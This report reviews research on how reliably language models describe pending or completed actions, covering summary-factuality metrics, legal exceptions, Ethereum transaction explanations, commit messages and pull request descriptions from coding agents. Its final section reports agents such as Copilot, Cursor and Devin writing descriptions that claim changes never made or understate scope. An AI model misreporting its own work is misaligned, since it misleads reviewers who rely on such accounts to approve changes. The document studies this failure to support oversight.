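Most action records are safer than a stroke report because they label the roles. For example, an email tool's `to` and `cc` fields identify who is addressed and who is copied. The risk is greater when two values look alike, such as two accounts at the same bank, or when the description uses the earlier conversation to explain who asked for what.

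### An index that separates entities, relations and quantities

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose measuring three kinds of error separately and then combining them. Their software extracts the named entities, the relations (who did what to whom) and the quantities from a source, from a human-written reference summary and from the model's summary. For each kind, it works out how far the three lists overlap and converts the result into a score, with higher scores for more faithful summaries. The composite index is the harmonic mean of the three:

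CHI = 3 ÷ (1/entity score + 1/relation score + 1/quantity score)

A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one score is low. In one of the paper's examples, a summary gives a company's growth as 18% when the source has 12%. The entity score is 0.92, the relation score is 0.89 and the quantity score is 0.36, so the index is about 0.6, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary average.

The idea is sound, but the paper's formula can't produce the 0.92 in the example. The entity and quantity scores each use five overlap measures between 0 and 1, two for desirable overlaps and three for undesirable ones. The formula raises *e* to the power of each measure, then divides the sum for the two desirable measures by the sum for all five. The highest possible score is therefore 2*e* ÷ (2*e* + 3), or about 0.64. The relation score has a sixth measure and an even lower maximum.

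The index is also too lenient for payments because it accepts any number within 5% of the original, to allow for rounding. The distorted payment description above would pass, since €2,540 is only 3.7% more than the correct €2,450.

Katwe and colleagues also give each kind's share of the errors they found:

| Kind of error | Financial texts | Legal texts | Medical texts | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
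| Quantities | 39.2% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Relations | 35.7% | 48.9% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Entities | 25.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

Financial texts had twice the share of quantity errors, which makes sense because they contained the most numbers, about 11 per document compared with 3 for news. But these figures are shares of errors, not error rates. Some of the summaries came from two older models (BART and T5) and some from people. Others were copies of the source's first three sentences, or summaries that the researchers had deliberately corrupted by swapping numbers and reversing relations, so the researchers probably planted some of the errors in the table.

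The index agreed only weakly with human judges on factual consistency, which matters most here. Across 16 summarization systems, its correlation with their ratings was 0.25, and the quantity score alone had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relationship. The paper's headline figure of 0.66 is for an average that also includes fluency, coherence and relevance. The index also needs a human-written reference summary, which a pending action doesn't have.

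### Conditions and exceptions

In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call *silent scope omission*, in which a model applies a general rule but skips an exception without any sign that it has done so. Their benchmark, NormBench, contains 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. The models had to convert each provision into branches that a program could follow.

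Take this invented rule: "Pay the invoice unless the client disputes it, but pay anyway if the disputed amount is under €100." It has three branches:

1. The client doesn't dispute the invoice: pay.
2. The client disputes €100 or more: don't pay.
3. The client disputes less than €100: pay.

The format requires each exception to appear both as a condition of its own branch and as an exclusion from the rule it overrides. Omitting "The client disputes the invoice" would leave the first branch without its exclusion, and a program could report the gap.

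In passages that contained an exception, Gemini 3 Pro found 55% of the phrases that trigger one, GPT-5.2 found 57% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 64%. Some of the misses may be failures to answer, since the three models returned a result for only 77–84% of the provisions.

The models had more trouble connecting an exception to the right rule than finding the exception. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for attachment in passages with no exception, 0.18 with one level of exception and 0.07 when exceptions had exceptions of their own. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.17 and then 0.13. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to nesting rather than length, because it persisted when they compared passages of similar length.

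These scores shouldn't be read as error rates for summaries, because a model could fail to produce a valid set of branches and still write "unless the client disputes it" in a sentence. The format is also demanding. Even the legally trained annotators initially agreed on the exact pattern of attachments only 66% of the time. Spelling out the branches didn't reliably help models answer legal questions either. On questions where an exception applied, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 26% to 32% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 42% to 38%.

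*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5-mini turn policy documents into rules with separate fields, and compared the fields with ones that people had filled in. Exceptions had a similarity of 0.91 and conditions only 0.44, the lowest of the five fields compared. This seems to contradict the findings above, but many rules have no exceptions, and two empty fields presumably count as a perfect match, which could explain the high score for exceptions. After a second model reviewed the rules and had the faulty ones repaired, the score for who must follow the rule rose from 0.54 to 0.66, but the score for conditions slipped to 0.43.

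Dana's agent has an easier task with the payment to Corvin Studios, because the record already has the condition in its own field, `cancel_if`. The model only needs to include the condition, without having to find it in a paragraph of legal prose. Code changes are more like the statutes, since a diff can contain several nested `if` statements, and a description has to get the nesting right.

### Hedges, tense and scope

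One of Tang and colleagues' error categories covers tense and modality (words such as "may" and "must"). In their example, a judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but the summary reported that the judge had allowed it. The best of their five models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, made a factual error of some kind in 4.4–13.6% of sentences, depending on the type of conversation and whether the summary was about a main topic or a side issue. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long obsolete, so these rates are only of historical interest.

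Newer models have made the same error. In the study of hospital calls, the summaries several times described a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. The equivalent for a pending action would be "Sent the revised quote to Maria Lund" when the email is still waiting for approval. A reviewer who believed this might conclude that there was nothing left to decide.

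Summaries can also change words of degree. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 doctors on a summarizing tool already in use. One summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which could have led to the wrong treatment. The doctors complained more often about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations.

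*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines a related change, in which a summary broadens a finding. "The drug reduced pain in these patients" describes what happened in one study, while "the drug reduces pain" is a claim about everyone. The researchers counted a summary as overgeneralized when it contained such a broad conclusion and the source didn't. An agent can make the same change by shortening "deletes log files older than 30 days" to "deletes log files". This broader version might at least make a reviewer look more closely. The opposite error, describing the deletion of all log files as the deletion of old ones, would be more dangerous, but the researchers' definition doesn't cover it.

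### The best available rates

In this table, only the figures for dates, names and hedges come from summaries, and they are from small samples or small models. The other figures come from related tasks and shouldn't be used to estimate how often a description will be wrong.

| Kind of detail | Best available rate | Models tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | No rate found for recent models' summaries; 28% of financial calculations wrong | Ministral 3 8B | Weak: a small model, tested on arithmetic |
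| Dates and order of events | Events in the wrong order in 6.5% of summaries (2 of 31) | One model, on hospital calls | Weak: very small sample |
| Negation | No rate found for recent models' summaries; answer unchanged by "not" in 37–71% of cases | Recent open and closed models | Good for questions, weak for summaries |
| Who did what to whom | Hallucination rates of 23–25%, with the wrong side of the body making up 45% of hallucinations | Four small open models, on stroke reports | Moderate for small models, weak for large ones |
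| Conditions and exceptions | No rate found for summaries; 36–45% of exception triggers missed in legal and policy texts | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Good for converting rules into branches, weak for summaries |
| Hedges and tense | No percentage found for recent models; drugs under consideration reported as given several times in 31 summaries | One model, on hospital calls | Weak: raters' comments, not a count |

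## Expert checks of transaction explanations and commit messages

Most of the error rates so far come from summaries of articles and conversations, where readers often disagree about what the source supports. Blockchain transactions and code changes are more like pending actions, and each leaves an exact machine record. An expert can usually tell whether a model's statement is true by checking it against that record. One study did this for explanations of Ethereum transactions, and another for commit messages.

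### What one signature can set off

Ethereum is a public ledger that also runs programs, called *smart contracts*. A user approves a transaction by signing it, and nobody can reverse it once the network has executed it. One signature can start a chain of calls between contracts that moves many tokens (units of value recorded on the ledger) between many addresses. Such chains are common in *decentralized finance*, or DeFi, where contracts serve as exchanges and lenders. In *MATEX*, Peng (2025) interviewed traders, developers and security auditors, who said they routinely signed transactions they didn't understand. Their wallet programs showed little more than a function name, a list of transfers and a fee estimate.

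TxSum, the benchmark that came out of those interviews, contains 187 real transactions. People with DeFi experience labeled 2,375 token movements in them, an average of 12.7 per transaction. For each transaction, a model receives the basic facts (such as sender, recipient and time), the full list of contract calls, the token transfers, and the net change in the user's balances. It must write a two- or three-sentence summary and explain each token movement.

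In one of the paper's examples, a user swaps 10 WETH, a token version of Ethereum's own currency, for 4,300 USDC, a token worth about one US dollar. Of the 4,300, 2,500 comes from an exchange called Uniswap and 1,800 from another called SushiSwap. The annotators describe each part with five attributes:

| Attribute | What it states | Example, for the Uniswap part | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
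| Action type | One of 14 kinds, such as swap, deposit or fee | Swap | Usually |
| Intent | The user's economic purpose | Exchange WETH for USDC | Only by inference |
| Mechanism | The contract and function used | Uniswap V3's swap function | Yes, if the contract's code is public |
| Precondition | What must be true for the step to succeed | The exchange holds enough USDC | Partly |
| Result | What changed on the ledger | USDC received, WETH spent | Yes |

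Even the model answer for this example makes a claim that the record doesn't support. It says the trade was split "due to insufficient liquidity in the first pool", meaning that Uniswap didn't hold enough USDC. Peng presents the answer as fully grounded, but the calls and transfers show only that the trade was split, and trading software also splits orders to get a better price. An expert with the record can be certain about amounts and recipients but much less certain about reasons.

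### Right outcome, wrong movements

Three researchers, each with at least three years' experience in blockchain security or development, rated the explanations without knowing which system had written them. To pass on outcome, a summary had to give the correct balance changes, fees and other important effects, such as new permissions. A summary that left out a fee of 0.1% or more of the amount failed, so this score reflects some omissions. To pass on faithfulness, the description of a movement had to give the right token, amount, direction and kind of action.

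| System | Outcome correct | Single movements faithful |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 71.2% | 53.4% |
| MATEX, with retrieval and an auditing step | 76.0% | 75.1% |

The single-pass model got the overall result right far more often than it got the steps right. At these rates, in an average transaction of 12.7 movements, the single-pass model would describe about six wrongly and MATEX about three.

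Much of the gap probably exists because the input already contains the user's net balance changes, so a model can copy the outcome. To describe a single movement, the model has to work out whether a transfer was a fee, a swap or just tokens passing through an intermediary. The tests of financial questions showed the same contrast between copying a figure and calculating one.

MATEX's advantage is much clearer for movements than for outcomes. In a paired comparison with the strongest alternative system, the difference in faithfulness was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in outcomes was not (p = 0.118). The three experts agreed fairly well, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1, which Peng used for further scoring, agreed with the experts in 86.4% of judgments. Most disagreements involved partial omissions, such as a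 small fee or an implied permission.

### How the auditing step works

MATEX divides the work into four steps, each done by a language model with its own instructions:

1. The *profiler* goes through the token movements, recognizes familiar patterns and gives each movement an uncertainty score.
2. For uncertain movements only, the *investigator* looks up the contract's published code and documentation. Its instructions are to return "no verifiable info found" if the search results don't answer the question.
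3. The *synthesizer* combines the record and the retrieved material into a draft.
4. The *auditor* compares the draft with the raw record, and either approves it or lists the errors.

The auditor must reject a draft that mentions a token, amount, address or function the record doesn't support, gives a movement the wrong action type, or omits a fee or side effect shown in the transfer list. Every transfer must appear exactly once, with the exact sender, recipient, token and amount. After a rejection, the system deletes the faulty material from its working notes before drafting again, because the model might repeat an error left in the notes, even with a correction added.

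Peng then removed one step at a time and had GPT-5.1 score the results:

| Version | Outcome correct | Single movements faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Without the profiler | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| Without the investigator | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Without the auditor | 72.2% | 62.5% |

Removing the auditor lowered scores by 10.7 percentage points on movements but only 1.1 on outcomes. Someone who checked only the outcome summaries would have concluded that auditing was nearly useless. GPT-5.1 did the scoring here, so the exact sizes of these drops are less certain than the expert ratings, but the difference between the two drops is large.

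Ordinary code could check that each transfer appears once and that the amounts match, and it would do this part of the auditor's work more reliably than a language model. The model is needed for questions such as whether a transfer was a fee.

The mandatory checks also have a gap, because they cover missing side effects only "if they appear" in the transfer list. An *approval*, which lets a contract spend the user's tokens later, isn't a transfer, and neither is a change in who controls a wallet. The auditor's broader job includes catching omitted effects and risks, but no mandatory check requires it to reject a draft that leaves out an approval.

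Auditing and retrieval also add time and cost. For complex transactions, MATEX took 39 seconds and cost about 12 cents on average, compared with 15 seconds and 3.5 cents for a single pass. The extra steps didn't make up for a weak model. The full system described 50.2% of movements faithfully with the small model Llama-3-8B, while a simpler single-agent system scored 67.6% with the much larger Qwen3-Max, the model used for the main results.

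### What the explanations did for users

Twenty active DeFi users each looked at nine transactions on an ordinary website for inspecting them. They saw three with only the site's own view, three with added explanations from the simpler one-agent system, and three with added explanations from MATEX. After each transaction, they answered three multiple-choice questions about its purpose, an action it included and its main risk.

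On complex transactions, people answered 35.3% of the questions correctly with the site's view alone, 52.9% with the one-agent explanations and 76.5% with those from MATEX. The sample questions have four options, one of which is sometimes "not sure", so guessing would get about 30% right, only a little less than people got with the site's view alone.

These percentages don't fit a group of 20. Each person saw one complex transaction in each condition, so 20 people would give 60 answers per condition, and no whole number out of 60 comes to 76.5%. But 39 out of 51 does, and 17 people would give 51 answers. All nine published percentages, for simple, medium and complex transactions, fit 51. Three participants' answers may therefore be missing from the results, although Peng gives the sample as 20. Even if those three people had answered every question about complex transactions wrong with MATEX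 and right with the other system, MATEX would still lead by 65% to 60%.

The same 20 people then decided whether to sign ten transactions, shown on screens that imitated a wallet's confirmation step. Five transactions came from real thefts, including the 2025 attack on the exchange Bybit, and five were harmless. Ten people saw only the raw data, and the other ten also saw MATEX's explanations.

| | Raw data | With MATEX |
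|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious transactions | 36% | 88% |
| Identified the threat | 28% | 72% |
| Refused harmless transactions | 12% | 8% |

The explanations made people refuse far more of the thefts, without making them refuse transactions indiscriminately. In 8 of the 50 decisions about thefts, people who had explanations seem to have refused without being able to name the threat.

The effect is large, but each percentage comes from 50 decisions by ten people. The significance tests wrongly treated those decisions as independent. The thefts were also famous, and Qwen3-Max came out after all of them, so the model may have recognized some from its training data. An attack that nobody had written about would be a harder test.

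Neither study gave anyone a deliberately wrong explanation, so the results don't show how often users would notice an error. Participants rated the MATEX explanations of complex transactions 3.7 out of 5 for clarity and trust, compared with 2.6 for the one-agent explanations. The expert ratings suggest that one movement in four was described wrongly, though the participants' trust may have been deserved on average.

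The transactions in TxSum had also already been executed. Before a user signs, no list of transfers exists, so a wallet has to simulate the transaction to get one. Prices and balances can change between the simulation and the execution, so a faithful explanation of the simulation could still be wrong about what happens.

### Ordinary bank payments

Peng excluded plain transfers of Ethereum's currency and other transactions with fewer than five token movements. The payment to Corvin Studios, with one payer, one payee and one amount, would have been too simple to include. Models almost certainly do better on such payments, but TxSum doesn't measure how much better.

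Nobody seems to have published an expert check of model-written descriptions of ordinary bank payments. The nearest evidence is from *LATTE* (2025), in which a model summarized bank customers' transaction histories from a set of statistics. A second model extracted the figures from a sample of the summaries, and ordinary code compared them with the true values. The length of the period covered was right in 98–99% of the summaries that gave it, and the share of days with a transaction was right in 92–99%. The figure for one merchant category was right whenever it was given, but only 25–38% of the summaries gave it. Leaving it out was an omission only if the reader needed it, which the test didn't cover.

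*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested models that explain alerts about possible money laundering. The rate of numerical inconsistencies, such as wrong amounts or timelines, was 0.11 for a model working alone, 0.06 with retrieved evidence, and 0.03 with verification and repair added. Retrieval and auditing each helped in MATEX too. But an alert draws on many transactions and on bank policy, so these rates don't apply to a single payment.

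### How experts classified commit messages

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three models write commit messages for the same 268 code changes. Two of the researchers checked all 804 messages, using a flowchart:

1. Does the message mean the same as the one a person wrote for this change? If so, it isn't a hallucination.
2. If the meaning differs, does the message clearly conflict with the code, with the task or with itself? If so, it is a hallucination, and the annotator chooses a type.
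3. If there is no conflict, does the message state specifically what changed? If so, it is informative. If not, as with "Minor refactoring in VRaptor", it is uninformative.
4. If the annotator can't answer question 2 without knowing more about the project, the message is marked "unsure".

| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the human message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
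| Different but informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Uninformative | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Hallucination | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |

Most of the hallucinations were *input inconsistencies*, in which the message misdescribes the change or mentions something that isn't in it. This category combines distortions and fabrications, so the study can't show which was more common.

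The guidelines don't count omissions as errors. An informative message can leave out parts of the change, as long as it states something specific and correct. "Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call" would pass, even though it doesn't mention the deleted permission check. The hallucination rates therefore exclude messages that could mislead a reviewer only by leaving something out.

If every message labeled "unsure" were a hallucination, Llama's hallucination rate would rise from 21.6% to 38.0%. Many of these messages gave a reason for the change, which a diff rarely contains. The same limit affected the intent attribute in TxSum.

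The same three models also wrote code review comments, which are supposed to point out problems, with hallucination rates of 43–47%. One comment objected to the name `orderPathKey`, which didn't appear in the change. The rates may have been much higher because finding a fault requires more judgment than describing an edit.

### When experts misread the record

One of the hallucinations that Liu and colleagues chose as an example may not be one. It concerns Nomad, a program that manages software across many computers. Nomad's servers stay in agreement through a protocol called Raft, and the change affects how they recover their settings from a file. In simplified form, it looks like this:

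```
-  settings = ReadPeersJSON(file)
+  if version < 3:
+      settings = ReadPeersJSON(file)
+  else:
+      settings = ReadConfigJSON(file)
```

CCT5's message was "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". The researchers say this misrepresents the change, which they describe as adding support for versions below 3. But the old code already called `ReadPeersJSON` for every version. The new code keeps that function for versions below 3 and adds a different one for version 3 and later. The programmer's message also describes the change as adding support for version 3. CCT5's message seems to give the right version, though "fix" may not be the best word for a new feature.

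The researchers apparently saw the `< 3` on an added line and took it for the new case. Models made a similar mistake in the tests on legal rules, where they were better at finding exceptions than at attaching them to the right rule. A person reviewing this change on an approval screen could misread the diff the same way and reject a correct description.

Another example is harder to judge. A programmer changed one variable in a line of test code from `$testCase` to `$testCaseClass`. Llama's message was "Fixing a typo in the TestingEnvironmentManipulator", which the researchers labeled a hallucination. The programmer may well have typed the wrong name by accident, in which case "typo" is accurate. But most reviewers would take "typo" to mean that the program works as before, and this line decides whether a test loads certain settings. Careful people could disagree about the label even though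 the record shows exactly which variable changed.

The annotators' agreement statistics support the same conclusion. After a first practice round on commit messages, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they refined the guidelines, it rose only to 0.38 in the second round. Discussion then raised it to 0.96, and they split the remaining messages and checked each other's labels. Agreement after discussion shows that two people settled on an answer, but not necessarily that the answer was right.

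The flowchart also relies on the human-written message being correct. If a programmer described the change wrongly and the model made the same mistake, the model's message would pass at question 1, before anyone compared it with the code.

Even if a few labels are debatable, roughly one in five messages from these models was wrong about the code. With 268 messages per model, the sampling error is up to 5 percentage points either way, so we can't tell from this study whether CCT5 or Llama was worse.

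### Why these models were unusually weak

All three models were small, with 220 million parameters in CCT5 and 7–8 billion in each of the other two. The researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) each one on a large collection of code changes and the messages people wrote for them. They also tried models of 70 and 72 billion parameters without fine-tuning, but didn't annotate the output because its wording was less similar to the human messages. Similarity to human wording is a poor reason to prefer a model if the aim is accuracy.

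Fine-tuning on human messages may have encouraged fabrication. Programmers often give reasons they learned from a meeting or a bug report, and a model trained to produce such reasons from the diff alone has to guess them. The training setup also limited CCT5 to 512 tokens of each change and the other two models to 1,024 tokens in total, so the models may not have seen the end of a long diff.

### Detecting the errors from a model's confidence

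Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic signals that might reveal a hallucination. Some measured how closely the generated message resembled the code or the human-written message. Others measured a model's confidence in each word, or how strongly each part of the code influenced the output.

They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen sound message. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. On commit messages, the best single signal reached 0.62, and a combination of signals reached 0.75. The combination worked nearly as well without the signals that require a human-written message for comparison, which wouldn't be available on an approval screen.

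The combined detectors were right 76–79% of the time. Most of the messages were sound, so a detector that never flagged anything would have done about as well, with its exact accuracy depending on whether uninformative messages counted. Confidence was also an unreliable guide. In the combined detector, higher raw scores from Qwen went with sound messages, but higher raw scores from Llama went with hallucinations. The researchers suspect that Llama was overconfident.

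Checking the text directly against the code seems more promising. *HalluJudge* (2026) did this for code review comments at the software company Atlassian. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean it caught every hallucination with no false alarms, and cost about a cent per comment. The task and models were different, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

### Measurements of newer models

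Larger models do far better on the available tests. In *CommitSuite*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write messages for 1,000 commits. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% on *authenticity*, a measure of whether a message avoids mentioning changes that the code doesn't contain. They also scored at least 99.7% on a measure of whether the message states what changed and covers all the affected files.

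If these scores are right, such fabrications are at least ten times rarer than the hallucinations in the small models' messages, but the gap may be smaller for several reasons. DeepSeek-V3, which did the scoring, was also one of the six models tested. The six models received related bug reports and discussions along with the code, whereas the small models had only the diff. A message can also misstate the effect of a real change without mentioning a change that doesn't exist.

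The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3's judgments with those of human judges on 300 commit messages. On authenticity, the model agreed with the human judges 90% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that the human judges failed about 48 of the messages and that DeepSeek-V3 passed about 10 of those, or roughly a fifth. Many of the 300 messages came from older tools that make crude mistakes, and the subtler errors of a good model are probably harder to catch.

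The score for human-written messages is also suspicious. The same judge rated only 49.6% of a random sample as authentic. Programmers often write vague or careless messages, but surely fewer than half describe changes that never happened. Two older tools, FIRA and KADEL, scored higher, at 69.3% and 76.1%. KADEL tends to produce stock phrases, and it scored only 1.7% on whether its messages were reasonable and logical. The judge may have been marking something other than truth, such as how specific a message was, but that wouldn't explain KADEL's high authenticity score.

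Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, used more recent models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An expert and a graduate student each rated 17 messages for each of 50 commits, without knowing which messages a person had written. Giving the models the *issue*, the bug report or request that led to the change, made messages clearer and generally more complete, while correctness stayed the same.

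Average ratings don't give an error rate. On the five-point scale for correctness, 5 means that the code or the issue supports every statement, and 3 means that the message has minor errors or unsupported information. An average of 4.5 could come from many messages with trivial faults or from a few with serious ones. The raters also accepted the issue as support, so they would count a reason taken from it as correct. The annotators who worked from the diff would probably have marked the same reason "unsure".

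Experts do not seem to have counted how many commit messages written by current models contain a false statement. The rate is very probably well below the 14–22% found for small models, but these studies can't show whether it is closer to 1% or 5%, a difference that matters a lot to someone who approves dozens of changes a day. The studies also used finished commits with known messages, while pull requests in real projects are often larger and pose additional problems.

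### Correct headlines, wrong particulars

The transaction and commit studies count errors in different units. TxSum scores each movement separately, so an explanation can get the total right but half the movements wrong. The commit study gives each message a single label, however many errors it contains, and a short message has few details to get wrong. An error rate of 20% per message therefore isn't evidence that models handle code better than transactions.

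To score code changes as TxSum scores transactions, evaluators would need to list the separate edits in each diff and check whether the commit message describes each one correctly. For the refund function, a model could correctly report that the change shortens the function and keeps the amount the same, but omit the deleted lines that checked the user's permission. Only an item-by-item check would catch that omission.

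Changes in a user's token balances may reveal little about what a transaction did. Peng describes one that looks like a routine administrative step but replaces the code that controls a user's wallet. Few or no tokens move, so a summary could accurately report that the user's balances are unchanged, yet the new code could let someone else empty the wallet later. The annotation rules for TxSum treat such changes as high priority and require the summary to mention them, even if there is no transfer to attach them to.

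## Pull request descriptions written by coding agents on GitHub

When a coding agent opens a pull request, it usually writes the description as well as the code. The diff is the record of its actions, and the change stays pending until someone merges it. GitHub keeps the description, diff and outcome together in public, so researchers can study what agents wrote in real use. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions strongly inconsistent with the code.

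The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that runs to the end of July 2025. Gong and colleagues kept only merged or closed pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). In this table, "flagged" descriptions are those scored as strongly inconsistent.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
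| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Codex opened 72% of the pull requests, so the overall rate depends heavily on Codex. Copilot opened only 12% but accounts for more than half of the flagged cases. Without Copilot, the overall rate would be 0.8%.

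### How the score works

The score combines three signals:

- *Scope* compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed.
- *File type* checks whether the change touches the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- *Task type* checks whether the wording suits the dataset's label for the pull request, such as "bug fix".

Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

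The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.61 counts as strongly inconsistent. If each signal also runs from 0 to 1, a description that fails completely on file type but is perfect otherwise scores 0.60 and is flagged. One that fails completely on scope alone scores 0.70 and passes. A two-line description of a huge change could therefore avoid being flagged, as long as the few things it mentions are right.

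None of the signals is based on the values or conditions in the code. If a change sets a time limit to 60 seconds and the description gives 90, the score can still be perfect because the length, the file types and the kind of task all match. The score can also be perfect for "Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call", the description that omits the deleted permission check.

An agent's writing style can also affect its score. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that Copilot writes long descriptions with many code samples, while Codex uses more headings and lists. Such habits may explain some of the difference between agents' scores, but probably not a twentyfold difference.

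### Claims of changes that the agent never made

Two annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions into eight types, starting from a list that GPT-5.2 had drafted. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the code, 22.0% omitted significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

The agents failed in different ways. In 74.0% of Copilot's cases, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. The most common problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%) was understating the scope of the changes. Most of Codex's cases involved either understated scope or placeholder text.

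These shares probably make omissions look rarer than they are. The annotators read 974 pull requests to find the 432 cases, and 374 of those were included only because the score had flagged them. The score easily detects a description that mentions tests when the change contains none, but a description that leaves out half the change may fail only on scope, which isn't enough to flag it.

### Why 1.7% is probably too low

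To test the score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labeled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was high, at 0.892 out of a possible 1. About three quarters of the descriptions flagged by the score were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it caught a little over half of all the misaligned ones (recall 0.548).

About 301 of the 406 flagged cases (406 × 0.742) should be real. If those are 54.8% of all the misaligned descriptions, the corrected total is about 550 (301 ÷ 0.548), or 2.4% of the pull requests.

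That correction is rough because the 600 pull requests weren't a random sample. The researchers stratified them by agent, task type and score so that unusual ones would be well represented. The published precision and recall imply that the sample contained 42 misaligned descriptions, and that the score flagged 31 pull requests, 23 of them correctly. Flagged cases made up 5% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full dataset. Oversampling flagged cases raises the measured recall, so the true recall could be well below 0.548.

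Among the 569 descriptions that the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. Applying that rate to all 22,841 unflagged pull requests gives about 763 misses, and adding the 301 real cases gives another estimate of the total, 4.6%. This may be too high, because stratifying by score probably put too many borderline cases among the 569. Weighting each group by its share of the full dataset would correct for that. Until someone does so, a range of 2% to 5% seems reasonable.

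The test counted "partially aligned" descriptions as aligned, so even a perfect score would rule out only gross mismatches. A description with nine true statements and one reversed condition would probably count as partially aligned. The rate is therefore little help in estimating how often descriptions contain a wrong detail, which the checks of commit messages were meant to measure.

### Pull requests opened before the code existed

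Copilot's high rate may be due to when it opened pull requests. During the period studied, it opened a draft as soon as it started work. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), the first title used to be the user's own prompt. If Copilot then failed or the user lost interest, the pull request would describe a requested or planned change that was never made. Gong and colleagues count the title as part of the description, so the "fabricated" claim could be the user's request.

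In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) confirmed in the same dataset that Copilot often opens pull requests before changing any files. In 99% of its pull requests that eventually contained tests, the commits present at the start changed no files. Most of these pull requests got code later, so the figure doesn't show how many stayed empty.

Gong and colleagues don't give that number either. They advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so they presumably came across such cases.

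Two other studies allow rough estimates. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Its category for failures of the agent or its provider included pull requests without commits. The 26 pull requests in that category had a median change of zero lines, so at least half of them were empty, which is between 4% and 9% of all the rejected fixes.

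The other estimate comes from pull requests that the dataset labels as adding tests. Haque and colleagues found that about 26% of Copilot's touched no test file. From a manual sample across agents, they judged that roughly a third of such pull requests changed no files at all. If that proportion holds for Copilot, about 9% of its test pull requests were empty. Gong and colleagues flagged 13.7% of Copilot's test pull requests, so empty ones could explain more than half of those flags. The estimate is only suggestive because it combines two studies with different filters, but it fits with the fact that only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests were merged.

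Descriptions could also become outdated when Copilot revised its code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced on 30 July 2025, just as the data end, that Copilot would update a pull request's title and description as it responded to feedback. Since March 2026, Copilot has also been able to write code on a branch before anyone opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). The 8.7% may therefore reflect a way of working that users can now avoid.

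An empty pull request wastes a reviewer's time but contains nothing harmful to approve. The 115 flagged pull requests that people merged are more worrying. They make up 0.6% of all merged pull requests in the study, before any correction for the score's errors.

### Whether reviewers noticed

People merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues call this "51.7% lower", but 51.7 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative drop is 65%. Most of the gap comes from Copilot's pull requests. Without them, it shrinks to about 20 points (62% versus 82%). For Cursor and Devin, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

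Gong and colleagues found that the association between mismatched descriptions and rejected pull requests remained after they controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. This does not show that reviewers rejected the changes because they noticed the mismatch. An agent that does a task badly may produce both bad code and a bad description, and a reviewer could reject the code without comparing it with the description.

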